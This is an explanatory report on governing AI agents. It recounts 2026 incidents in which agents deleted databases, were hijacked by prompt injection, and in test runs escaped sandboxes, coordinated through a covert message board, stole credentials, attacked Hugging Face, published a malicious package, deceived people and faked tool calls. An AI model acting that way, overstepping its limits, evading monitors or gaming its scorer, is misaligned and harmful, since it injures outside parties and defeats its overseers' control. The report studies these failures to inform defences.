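# How organisations govern and contain AI agents that misbehave or attack others

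## What is an AI agent in a company, and how can it go wrong?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can take actions in computer systems as well as produce text. For example, an agent can fix a broken web page by changing the code and putting the new version online, whereas a chatbot would describe the repair. Companies use agents for tasks such as writing software and sorting support requests, and give them the passwords, access to internal systems and internet connection they need. In 2026, some agents broke into outside organisations that no one had told them to attack. *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* (O'Flaherty, 2026) mentions attacks on the AI company Hugging Face and an Australian national healthcare database.

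An agent's operator is the organisation that runs it, whether or not that organisation built the model. The provider is the company that supplies the model. An affected party is an outside organisation or person whom the agent harms or attacks.

### How an agent works

The model only produces text, and ordinary software around it, called the harness, does the rest. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the tools the model may call, a description of the working environment and the user's request. It sends this prompt to the model, which returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats until the model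 returns a message without a tool call. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and no person sees them before they run unless someone has set the harness to ask first.

Since the model acts only through the harness, the harness is a natural place to block an action. But it may cover less than an operator assumes. Codex has a sandbox, an isolated environment for running an agent's code, though Bolin notes that it applies only to the built-in command tool. Tools that a user adds from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

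The agent's working memory is the prompt. Every model can handle only a limited amount of text in one call, so when a task runs long, the harness replaces the history with a shorter version. Many agents also have a long-term store. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this store from short-term memory, which keeps track of the current task. Anything that enters the long-term store, true or false, can influence later work.

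An agent may also hold credentials, the secret keys and tokens that prove to another system that their holder may act there. An agent with a credential for the company's cloud account can do whatever that credential permits, which is often more than its task needs. Outbound access matters as much. It is the set of network destinations an agent can reach, directly or through another service.

AI agents differ from older automation in how little the user has to specify. The user sets a goal, and the agent works out the steps. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives "minimise downtime for this server" as a typical goal. Five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain co-wrote the guidance, and CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies, announced it on 1 May.

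### An example: the software-maintenance agent

A company that sells invoicing software to other businesses might run an agent that reads support tickets, finds and fixes the fault in the code, installs any packages (ready-made components of code) the repair needs, and can restart servers. The company would rent the model from a provider and pay for each call.

| Tool | What the agent does with it | Credential or access |
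|---|---|---|
| Support desk | Reads tickets that customers write; posts replies | Its own account |
| Code repository | Reads and edits code; proposes changes for release | A token that opens every repository in the company |
| Command line | Runs commands and tests in a sandbox | A user account inside the sandbox |
| Package installer | Downloads packages from a public registry | No credential, but outbound access to the registry |
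| Server control | Restarts the servers behind the live product | A cloud key that the operations team also uses, and that can delete servers too |
| Notes | Saves what it has found out for later tasks | Read and write access to its own store |

The company is imaginary, but its setup is fairly ordinary, and so are its two flaws. The repository token grants too much access, and the agent shares the cloud key with people. Lazer and colleagues rate autonomy from 0, for a model that gives one answer per request, to 4, for a system that plans, acts and learns continuously. This agent is at about level 3 because it plans, acts and checks its results with little oversight. They rate the security risk at that level as high.

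### Three kinds of failure

The simplest failure is a damaging mistake within granted access, where the operator has allowed this kind of action but the agent gets the facts wrong. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, by Alexey Grigorev (writing as alexeyondata), describes an example from February 2026. Grigorev, who runs an online course platform, was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a different website to Amazon's cloud. The file that recorded which cloud systems already existed was still on his old computer, so the agent's first attempt created duplicates. He told the agent to remove them. Meanwhile, he copied over an archive from the old computer, and the agent unpacked it and loaded the old record, which described the live course platform. The agent's next command destroyed everything listed in that record, including the automatic backups and the database with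 two and a half years of student work. Grigorev saw the command beforehand and let it run because it looked logical. Amazon's support staff found a copy he could not see and restored it after about 24 hours. His students, who had no part in the move, could not use the platform until then.

This can happen at large companies too. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that Amazon Web Services had an outage in December after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding tool, make changes. Amazon calls it user error, which may be fair, but the agent could have made a mistake too. Grigorev, the coder who lost his database, similarly blames himself for letting an agent run commands that he should have run by hand.

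An out-of-scope action is one that the agent was technically able to take but no one had authorised, and that it took in pursuit of its task. O'Flaherty's article frames the problem as the gap between what an agent is allowed to do and what it is capable of. An agent took such an action in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. According to TechRadar's *'It took 9 seconds'*, a coding agent called Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, hit a credential mismatch. It searched for another token and found one in an unrelated file. The token was meant for managing web addresses, but Railway, which hosted the data, had not limited it to that purpose. The agent used it to delete the live database. Railway kept the backups on the same storage volume, so the deletion removed them too.

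*An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) reports that the outage lasted more than 30 hours and that rental firms lost access to their bookings until PocketOS recovered the data. When asked for an explanation, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken and wrote "you never asked me to delete anything". This explanation is poor evidence of why the model acted, since a model can generate a plausible account of almost anything. One of the broken rules prohibited destructive commands without the user's approval, but a rule written into a prompt can only influence what the model does, not block an action. Containment goes further by using technical limits to keep an agent's actions and their effects inside an intended boundary.

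Finally, an attacker can take over an agent by feeding it instructions, which security researchers call prompt injection. The model receives web pages, emails and tickets as text alongside the operator's instructions, and it may follow instructions they contain. Cline, which makes a coding agent, had set up a Claude-based agent to sort public problem reports about its product. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that any user of the code-hosting site GitHub could file a report and that the agent could run commands, a combination it likens to letting every GitHub user run commands. The weakness exposed the credentials Cline used to publish its software. A researcher, Adnan Khan, reported it on 1 January 2026. Cline did nothing until he went public on 9 February. It then removed the agent within half an hour but deleted the wrong credential. On 17 February an unknown party used the one that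 was still active to publish an altered version of Cline's program.

That version installed a second AI agent, OpenClaw, on users' machines without their consent. It stayed available for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) repeats a security blog's figure of roughly 4,000 downloads. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists both Cline and its users among those harmed. The harm was small, since OpenClaw is a legitimate program and Cline found no sign that anyone had taken user data. Luck played a large part, because whoever held the token could have shipped something worse.

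Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* draws nearly the same distinctions, based on the company's internal log of agent misbehaviour. It separates honest mistakes, "overeager" behaviour and prompt injection, and adds a fourth cause, a model that pursues a goal of its own, which the company said it did not then see in practice. To an operator, that fourth case would look like any other out-of-scope action, and the immediate defence would still be to block it.

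The line between a mistake and an out-of-scope action can be unclear because people give vague instructions. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it might have belonged to a colleague. Anthropic built an automatic checker to catch actions that go beyond what the user approved, but it missed 17% of 52 real examples. In most of the misses that the company examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to.

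For the maintenance agent, all three failures could begin with a ticket complaining that invoices load slowly. The agent might restart the wrong server and cut off every other customer for a morning. It might trace the delay to a supplier's system, find an old password for that system in a repository it can open, and log in to fix the problem, which would mean the company had broken into its supplier's system. Or the ticket might come from an attacker and contain instructions to add a few lines of code to the product, which would reach every customer in the next release.

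### Why the usual controls fit badly

Companies have long experience of controlling people, whom they hire, train and give a login, and programs, which follow their code. In *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) argue that an agent is neither, so controls built for people or programs fit it poorly. They work for Aurite AI, which builds control software for agents, and they offer design reasoning without measured results, so their paper cannot show how often this poor fit causes harm. Their description of agents is sound, and the six government agencies, which have no commercial interest in the matter, make several of the same points.

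A reviewer can't list in advance every call an agent will make to other systems, as they could for a fixed program, because the model picks the tool and fills in the details as it runs. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that identical prompts can lead to different actions. Network rules are too coarse to solve this problem. Oswal and Cadeddu point out that a rule that lets an agent reach the payments system doesn't specify which payments it may make.

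Agents can also act too quickly for people to stop them. The key measure is time to stop, which runs from an agent's first out-of-scope action until it can take no more. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, faster than anyone reading a log could react. Requiring a person to approve each action solves the timing problem, but approvers tire. Claude Code's users accept 93% of its requests for approval, by Anthropic's count, and although most of those requests are presumably harmless, the company reports that people stop paying close attention. Operators therefore turn to automatic controls, such as reasoning monitoring (also called chain-of-thought monitoring), which is the automated review of the reasoning a model writes while it works. Another is a shutdown control, or kill switch, which stops an agent without depending on its cooperation.

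Agents, unlike employees, can also start work without going through a hiring process. Anyone who can call a provider's API, the interface through which programs use a model, can create an agent, and some agents start sub-agents of their own. An agent may exist for only one task. Oswal and Cadeddu expect that if a person must register each agent in advance, either the requirement will lapse or it will cause such delays that staff run agents without registering them. The company's list of agents would then include only those whose users followed the rules.

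Shared credentials make the damage hard to trace. When an agent uses an employee's login, the logs attribute its actions to the employee. The agencies describe a purchasing agent with broad rights over finance and contracts. An attacker who compromises one minor tool in its workflow gains those rights and approves payments, and the audit log looks legitimate. The purchasing agent lacks an agent identity, a distinct, revocable credential that ties each action to one agent and its human owner.

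Older security practices are still useful. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners want companies to govern agents within their existing security frameworks, and they strongly emphasise least privilege, giving an agent only the access its current task needs. A token limited to managing web addresses would have saved PocketOS's database.

### The people involved

At the invoicing company, the board oversees the business and decides how much risk it will accept. The chief information security officer (CISO) is the executive responsible for security and would run the response to an incident. The agent's business owner, the head of customer support, is the manager who wanted the agent and benefits from it. Internal audit checks whether the controls exist and work, independently of the CISO and the business owner. The provider is outside the company and can change or withdraw the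 model, but it does not decide which keys the agent holds. The board and executives can practise their parts in a tabletop exercise, where they talk through a simulated incident. The six agencies ask companies to state in policy who owns the risk of an agent and who is legally accountable for it. They also advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Restarting the live product's servers is not such a task, so someone at the invoicing company needs to have decided that the risk of letting the agent do it is worth taking.

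## What happened when AI agents attacked outside organisations in 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI disclosed this on 21 July. Within a week, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that agents in their own tests had also attacked real people and companies. All of these agents were taking cybersecurity tests, in which they had to attack a practice target, but they went on to attack targets that no one had given them.

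### The test at OpenAI

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, the agent gets a program with a known weakness and must turn that weakness into a working attack. It proves success by retrieving a hidden piece of data called the flag. The instructions allowed it to use only the specified weakness.

According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran the test without its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests in its products. It also let some agents reason for far longer than a customer's agent can. One of the two models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. The other was an unreleased research model trained to persist with hard tasks and collaborate with other agents. The research model powered about 95% of the agents in the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior,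 reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI let them study its records on its premises for six days.

With the classifiers off, safety depended on isolating the agents. Each agent ran in its own sandbox, with no direct connection to the internet and no intended way to contact the other agents. But many tasks require software packages, so OpenAI let the agents fetch these through its own installation of Artifactory, a commercial package service. Every agent could therefore reach Artifactory, which could reach the internet.

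### How the package service became a message board

The problem began in training, two months before the attack. Simon Willison, who built a timeline from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, dates the start of the research model's training run to 7 May. The next day an agent received a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it depended on online files the agent could not open. The agent tried to get the files through Artifactory, failed, and happened to leave a file of its own there. On 12 May an agent with a similar problem deliberately left a note asking any other agent that had the missing file to upload it. Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own, using Artifactory as a message board.

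The agents could do this without breaking into anything because OpenAI had given them all the same Artifactory credential, which they used to write files as well as fetch packages. The sandboxes separated the agents from one another, but Artifactory still connected them.

By 26 May some agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, partly by following tips from the board. A month later, agents taking ExploitGym gave themselves administrator rights over Artifactory. OpenAI noticed several warning signs, but took Artifactory offline only after heavy traffic from the agents crashed it on 4 July. OpenAI then rebuilt the service, removed the shared credential from new tests and blocked the flaw that agents had used to gain administrator rights. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

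These repairs fixed the known faults but kept the design, in which Artifactory stood between the sandboxes and the internet. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents reached an outside website again. By that evening they also had a new message board, this time made of folder names. Wijk and colleagues point out that creating a folder required no more permission than installing a package, so removing the shared credential could not have prevented the new board.

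On 9 July an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, but they covered only the direct route. The agent then went through Artifactory, using a flaw that neither OpenAI nor the service's developer had known about.

The agents also looked for a base outside OpenAI where they could run anything. They found one the same day in a cybersecurity test application that a customer had put on Modal, a cloud provider. The application accepted requests from anyone, without a login. Modal's own platform was unharmed, but its customer was affected before the attack on Hugging Face had properly begun. A user of a storage platform that OpenAI does not name was also affected by then. The agents had found that user's leaked credentials and used the account to store stolen data and attack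 files.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On the morning of 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the message board. All 14 still worked, and they allowed anyone holding them to read and upload files. The control failure was outside both companies' networks, because users had let their credentials become public and no one had revoked them.

The ability to upload files mattered because Hugging Face automatically processes the datasets its users upload. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a malicious dataset that abused this process to run code on a worker, one of the machines that do the processing. According to OpenAI's timeline, early on 11 July (UTC) the agents obtained a worker's configuration, including credentials for Hugging Face's live systems. By about 4 p.m. that day, they were running their own commands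 on a worker. Hugging Face had let strangers' files reach code that could act on a machine holding valuable credentials.

Those credentials gave the agents too much access. According to OpenAI, the agents took less than 13 hours to go from running code on a single worker to having administrator-level access across several clusters, the groups of machines on which Hugging Face runs its services. Least privilege would have slowed the agents down, and in some places it did. For example, one GPT-5.6 agent took a worker's temporary credentials and tried to use them to read secrets elsewhere in the cluster, but was refused. Other agents found credentials with wider rights.

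On 12 July the agents used a stolen key to connect their base on Modal to Hugging Face's private network. This got them past the network protections around the company's source code, and they copied four private repositories. The next day they changed one private repository and opened a draft code change, which never reached a release. Hugging Face shut them out the same day.

In all, the agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face workers. The company's investigators recovered about 17,600 separate actions, according to the summary of their report reproduced in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The true total is probably higher, since the investigators had to reconstruct the actions from logs on the base at Modal. The figure also includes preparation. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists 7,677 actions on 11 July and nearly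 5,000 over the previous two days, before the agents had compromised a worker.

The agents did little damage compared with the access they gained. They collected passwords for databases, keys to the company's internal messaging and dozens of keys to other companies' services. Hugging Face found that the only customer content they opened was five datasets whose names and files suggest a link to ExploitGym or a similar test. They did not alter any public model or dataset. They seem to have left the rest alone because it had no bearing on their test. An attacker who wanted money or customer data could have done far more damage with the same access.

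### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. Wijk and colleagues count about 1,200 that used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, of which about 700 took part in the attack. Together they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part.

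Hugging Face concluded that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI reached broadly the same conclusion in its report. Wijk and colleagues, however, found that within hours of setting up the main board, agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags and could produce the right one for any task. The agents searched Hugging Face mainly for clues about how to fool a second check, which they had inferred from the paper describing the test. They expected this check to read the record of their work and fail any agent that had not used the specified weakness. OpenAI had never switched such a check on, so the agents could have received full marks by handing in the flags they already had.

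The two accounts overlap. Wijk and colleagues examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scoring system and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. An AI model classified the agents, and the investigators did not check its labels in detail. At least one leading agent acted without a clear plan, on the chance that Hugging Face held something useful.

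The agents often knew that they were going beyond their task. One wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued, reasoning that its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. Misgivings seldom changed what an agent did. The investigators found one agent that refused to take part and another that blocked a plan to email a dataset's owner from a hijacked account. The second agent objected to the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), although it had itself found the credentials and the weakness that gave access to Hugging Face. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

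Many agents worked for the group even when this hurt their own results. One long-running agent handed out hundreds of assignments and appointed others to recruit agents that had little time left. These recruits ran experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing but might show the rest how the scoring worked. Even an agent that still had a very large budget let the others persuade it to end its run early for such an experiment. It decided that its own result was probably lost anyway and concluded, "Sacrifice rational". A company that assesses each agent alone, assuming it will stick to its own task, would miss this behaviour.

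At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts the investigators studied contain faked tool calls, where the transcript shows one command but the agent ran another. All the fakes they found were small experiments aimed at the automated scorer, not people. OpenAI reports that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read. That is hard to reconcile with the false entries in the transcripts it gave the investigators, unless the monitors use a different record.

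There are reasons to be cautious about these findings. OpenAI chose the dates that the investigators could examine and had the right to redact their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. The three investigators also had far too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it misled them. The counts of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than the accounts of motive.

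### Why it happened

OpenAI blames a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. The evidence for the impossible tasks is good. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. On average, agents discussed each unsolved task nearly 50 times as often as each of the others. ExploitGym's developers had warned that some tasks might be impossible, because a real weakness in a program does not always allow an attack.

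Agents that reasoned for longer were also more likely to end up on the board. There they found requests and assignments from other agents, which they may have treated as instructions, much as in a prompt injection.

An impossible task can explain why an agent would look for another way, but not why it would break into another company instead of giving up. OpenAI attributes that to its own training, in which the model learned by trial and error and received a reward when it completed a task. In one exercise, an agent had to set the time on a social media post, but the page it was given had no way to do so. It took control of the machine and changed the time there, and the training software rewarded it. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during a training run that fed into the research model. Agents also learned to share more serious material through improvised channels,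 probably because OpenAI had rewarded them for collaborating through an official one. The phrase "rare combination" therefore seems a little generous, because the agents had learned these habits over months of training, even though the tasks and the message board were accidents.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at once, including all the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues could not find out why, but they suspect that an outside process killed these agents. The remaining agents continued the attack until Hugging Face shut them out. On 19 July, agents in further tests took over parts of OpenAI's own research systems. This finally set off the alert that led OpenAI to connect its tests with the attack.

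### The AI Security Institute's test

AISI gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools and so that the test would resemble what a human attacker can do. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a comparison of two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for agents to attack. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models and had the providers' cyber classifiers switched off.

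AISI found 19 out-of-scope actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them in 9 of its 43 runs (about one in five), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in 1 of its 35 runs. The actions were not independent, because most belonged to one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. That agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used those accounts.

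That agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It looked up the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the change. When someone challenged the code in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also tried to get real people, or their AI coding tools, to run files it sent them. And it planted prompt injections, which are hidden instructions, where it expected other companies' AI agents to read them.

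The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it in an isolated environment, so it could do no damage. There was no technical barrier to stop the attacks. AISI found no lasting harm, but concedes that in several cases it was only narrowly avoided, and that people's vigilance prevented it.

AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but by then the agents had been acting against outsiders for up to three days. They began on 25 July, and nobody was watching the test as it ran. AISI discovered the activity on the morning of 28 July, when its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from.

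Difficult tasks again partly explained the attacks. In some runs, a badly configured prompt led the agent to conclude, wrongly, that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. But agents also attacked outsiders in runs where they had everything they needed to solve it properly. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone because it assumed that a model with safety training would not need the instruction. It had also assessed the risk of open internet access when models were weaker, and did not revisit that assessment quickly enough.

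In July, AISI could not tell whether the agent had understood that its targets were real. In October, it replayed the scenario for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not lower the attack rate. When asked separately about such an attack, the model often judged it harmful. It seems that Mythos 5 could recognise the harm but did not reliably act on that recognition during a task. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to real work.

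### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that it reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into real systems. The six runs made up three incidents, each affecting a different organisation, the earliest in April. Anthropic reached two of the organisations before publishing, and neither had noticed anything.

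Claude's task in the tests was to find a flag on another machine. The prompt stated that everything was a simulation with no internet access, but the machines had a live connection because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that ran the test environment. Neither company had properly checked for internet access, and neither was watching the tests in real time. The prompt also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag.

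The most serious incident involved Claude Opus 4.7. Irregular had invented a target company whose name happened to match a real website. In four runs, Claude had trouble reaching the fictional target, found the real company online and attacked it instead. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, it eventually recognised that the system was real but didn't stop. In two, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

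Mythos 5 harmed a company it had not singled out as a target. It found a document that instructed a fictional company's developers to install a package that did not exist, so it wrote a malicious package with that name and published it on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account and initially concluded that it needed a phone number to get one, so it tried to obtain money to pay for the number. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. The model obtained that company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems.

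Early in the run, Mythos 5 had noted that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because its systems showed the year as 2026. The year was correct, but the model took it as a sign that the environment was staged. A model's estimate of the date comes from its training data and can lag behind the real date, so this sort of error is likely to recur.

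The third model, an internal research model, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later identified the application as unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the application was real, and stopped.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the test set-up was more at fault than the models' aims. It saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and argued that Claude had mostly done what the test asked while mistaken about where it was. This argument has some merit, since a person told that a network was a simulation might also attack a realistic-looking server on it.

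Still, false belief does not explain every case. Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that its target was real. In AISI's replay, telling the model the truth about its target did not change how often it attacked. By October Anthropic was using stronger language about the AISI case. Its *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) called Mythos 5's conduct there "a severe form of dishonesty", which faults the model's behaviour rather than the test set-up.

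Anthropic also saw some sign of progress, because only the newest of its three models stopped on its own. However, that model had already broken into a company by then, and Anthropic acknowledges that the three models were in different situations.

### How the cases differ

OpenAI's agents broke through a boundary the company had in place. Anthropic believed it had a boundary too, but none had ever existed. AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, which they used for an unintended purpose.

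| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access the operator intended | None directly; packages through one service | None | Open, for downloading tools |
| Internet access the agents had | A route through the package service | An open connection | As intended |
| What the agents had been told | Use only the specified weakness | Everything is simulated and there is no internet | Nothing about leaving outsiders alone |
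| Who first noticed an attack | The affected party | The operator, in a review of old records | The operator's security team |
| From the start of the attack until the operator knew | 9 days | About 3 months for the earliest | Up to 3 days |

Anthropic's incidents would have been prevented if someone had tried to open an outside website from inside the test environment before the first run, because the connection would have worked when it should have failed. The same check at OpenAI would have been falsely reassuring, because the direct route was closed. OpenAI needed to check which other services its agents could reach, and what those services could reach. At AISI the check would have shown only that the agents could reach outside websites, which everyone already knew. The operator there needed either to block every destination the task didn't require or to watch what the agents did with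 their access.

Not all of the attacks required advanced hacking. OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws, but Claude got into real companies through weak passwords and pages that required no login, and the Mythos 5 agent at AISI relied largely on deceiving people. An operator's agents could therefore break into someone else's systems even if they are not capable of advanced hacking.

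## How far do these incidents apply to ordinary companies?

The agents that attacked outsiders in July were taking hacking tests with some of their safeguards off, and few businesses use agents that way. An ordinary company's support agent is unlikely to spend days breaking into another firm. But agents doing routine work also tend to work around obstacles instead of stopping, and the harm they do as a result depends mostly on what they can access.

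### What the tests lacked

Unlike agents in normal use, the agents in these incidents had instructions to attack something and ran with the classifiers off. Some of OpenAI's agents also had an unusually long time to work on tasks that may have been impossible.

OpenAI later measured how much its production software would have helped. It built a test of how often a model tries to compromise systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. It then replaced the light system prompt (standing instructions) it uses for research models with the harness and system prompt of a product it sells. This could cut the rate by more than 99%.

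The effect is large, but the result is preliminary. In its report, OpenAI credits the ChatGPT harness in one passage and the Codex harness in another, and it writes that the rate "can" fall this far, so the usual drop may be smaller. The ratio also doesn't show how many attempts remain. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and a hundredth of that is seven. This estimate is crude, because agents recruited one another and seven might never have got started, but a single agent was enough to find the 14 leaked credentials.

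A company gets the full benefit only if it uses the finished product. The invoicing company rents a model and runs it in its own software, so it would still have the provider's classifiers but would have to write its own system prompt and build its own checks.

Codex also offers an auto-review mode, in which a second model examines tool calls that need elevated permissions and either blocks them or asks the user. OpenAI ran it on records of the attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. Anthropic ran a similar test in September. The classifiers on Claude Fable 5, one of its released models, would have blocked all three incidents the company disclosed in July, and Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two. Both companies were testing their own products on attacks they already knew about, which makes the products look more effective than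 they are. Claude Code's auto mode had missed 17% of real examples of everyday overreach.

The models in all three of Anthropic's incidents had one safeguard in place, their normal safety training. Anthropic pointed out in July that they were not the "helpful-only" versions it sometimes uses in tests. Ordinary operators rely on the same training, and it did not stop these attacks.

### Similar behaviour on routine tasks

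In OpenAI's records, agents looked for ways around their limits even when their task did not involve hacking. The agent that first tried to get through the package service was filling in a spreadsheet. On 13 May another agent was using its web access to look for a protein database file. OpenAI reports that when its searches failed, it picked up a Hugging Face user's leaked credential and used it to keep searching. A third agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a flaw that let it reach the original, copied the answer and received a reward. All of this happened in training, without the safeguards that customers get, so it is better evidence of what the models had learned than of what a customer would see.

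By September Anthropic had also revised its July view that Claude attacked real companies because it believed they were part of a simulation. It now attributed the incidents partly to recklessness, where the model keeps trying to solve its task even when this could cause harm, and biased reasoning, where it interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. Neither is specific to hacking. In a business test, Fable 5 reasoned its way into price-fixing, which it had earlier described as unethical.

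More direct evidence comes from Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October. Claude had:

- run commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw
- submitted sensitive forms on real websites, including a false tip to the police
- reached data that the owner had put behind a token or a fee
- used link-shortening services to get around limits in its own tool for fetching web pages

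Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic rates the real-world impact as minimal and the behaviour as much less severe than the July incidents. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026), Anthropic attributes most of the cases to "persistence", meaning that when Claude could not complete a task as given, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

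The link-shortening case should interest any company that restricts an agent's tools, because the agent got past a limit built into the tool itself. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its monitoring catches such behaviour. According to Anthropic, AISI has also stopped enabling internet access as standard in its cyber tests. A business whose agents answer customers or order supplies cannot turn off their internet access.

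### Anthropic's search of 481 million records

The October cases were mild, and a much larger search suggests that severe ones are rare. Anthropic's July review had missed some test runs with internet access. When the company checked them in August, it found a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

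Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, the records of individual runs. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts the scan picked out. The review found the four known incidents again and nothing of similar or greater severity.

However, Anthropic says the records included the work of its Frontier Red Team (which tests for dangerous capabilities), many evaluations unrelated to hacking, training environments, logs of sub-agents "and more". These were not records of customers' agents, so the search reveals little about agents in ordinary companies.

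The four incidents don't yield a useful failure rate for Anthropic's own agents either, because the risk depends so heavily on the situation that an overall average means very little. They comprised seven of 481 million runs, but the initial scan found no sign of internet access in about 98% of the transcripts. In AISI's test, where the agents had a difficult target and an open connection, Mythos 5 attacked outsiders in 9 of 43 runs.

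The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* concludes that the weak point is the places where companies test models without safeguards, rather than models escaping in general. That seems right for the severe attacks, but it does not account for the October cases, some of which arose outside hacking tests.

### Failures at ordinary companies

The database losses at PocketOS and at Alexey Grigorev's course platform are closer to what most companies should worry about. In both cases, the agent used valid access and routine commands, so a classifier designed to detect hacking would probably not have blocked them.

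An Australian case from August looks more like the July attacks, on a very small scale. *AI agent hacks gym booking system* (Sharma, 2026) retells a report by the broadcaster ABC about Andrew, who works for an AI company. He asked OpenClaw, running on Claude, to book him a place in a popular morning class. The agent found a flaw in the gym's booking software that let it reserve classes months earlier than the system was supposed to allow. It also removed another person from a waitlist, which Andrew had not asked it to do.

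Sharma calls this Australia's first known autonomous cyber attack, though that name overstates the harm, which was that someone lost their place in a queue. Still, the agent exploited a flaw in an outside organisation's system while running an errand, and nobody had given it a hacking task or released it in a test.

A handful of public cases cannot show how common such failures are. A company that quickly restores its database from a backup has little reason to tell anyone what happened.

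### What the surveys can show

Surveys include some companies that don't disclose their incidents publicly. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on a survey of 202 technology and security leaders by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates. Agents had acted outside their intended scope at 65% of the companies. About 29% reported a measurable impact on the organisation, and 35.6% had caught a near miss before it caused material harm.

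The last two figures add up to almost exactly 65%, so the headline number probably includes the near misses. If so, more than half of the companies in that 65% caught the problem before it did material harm.

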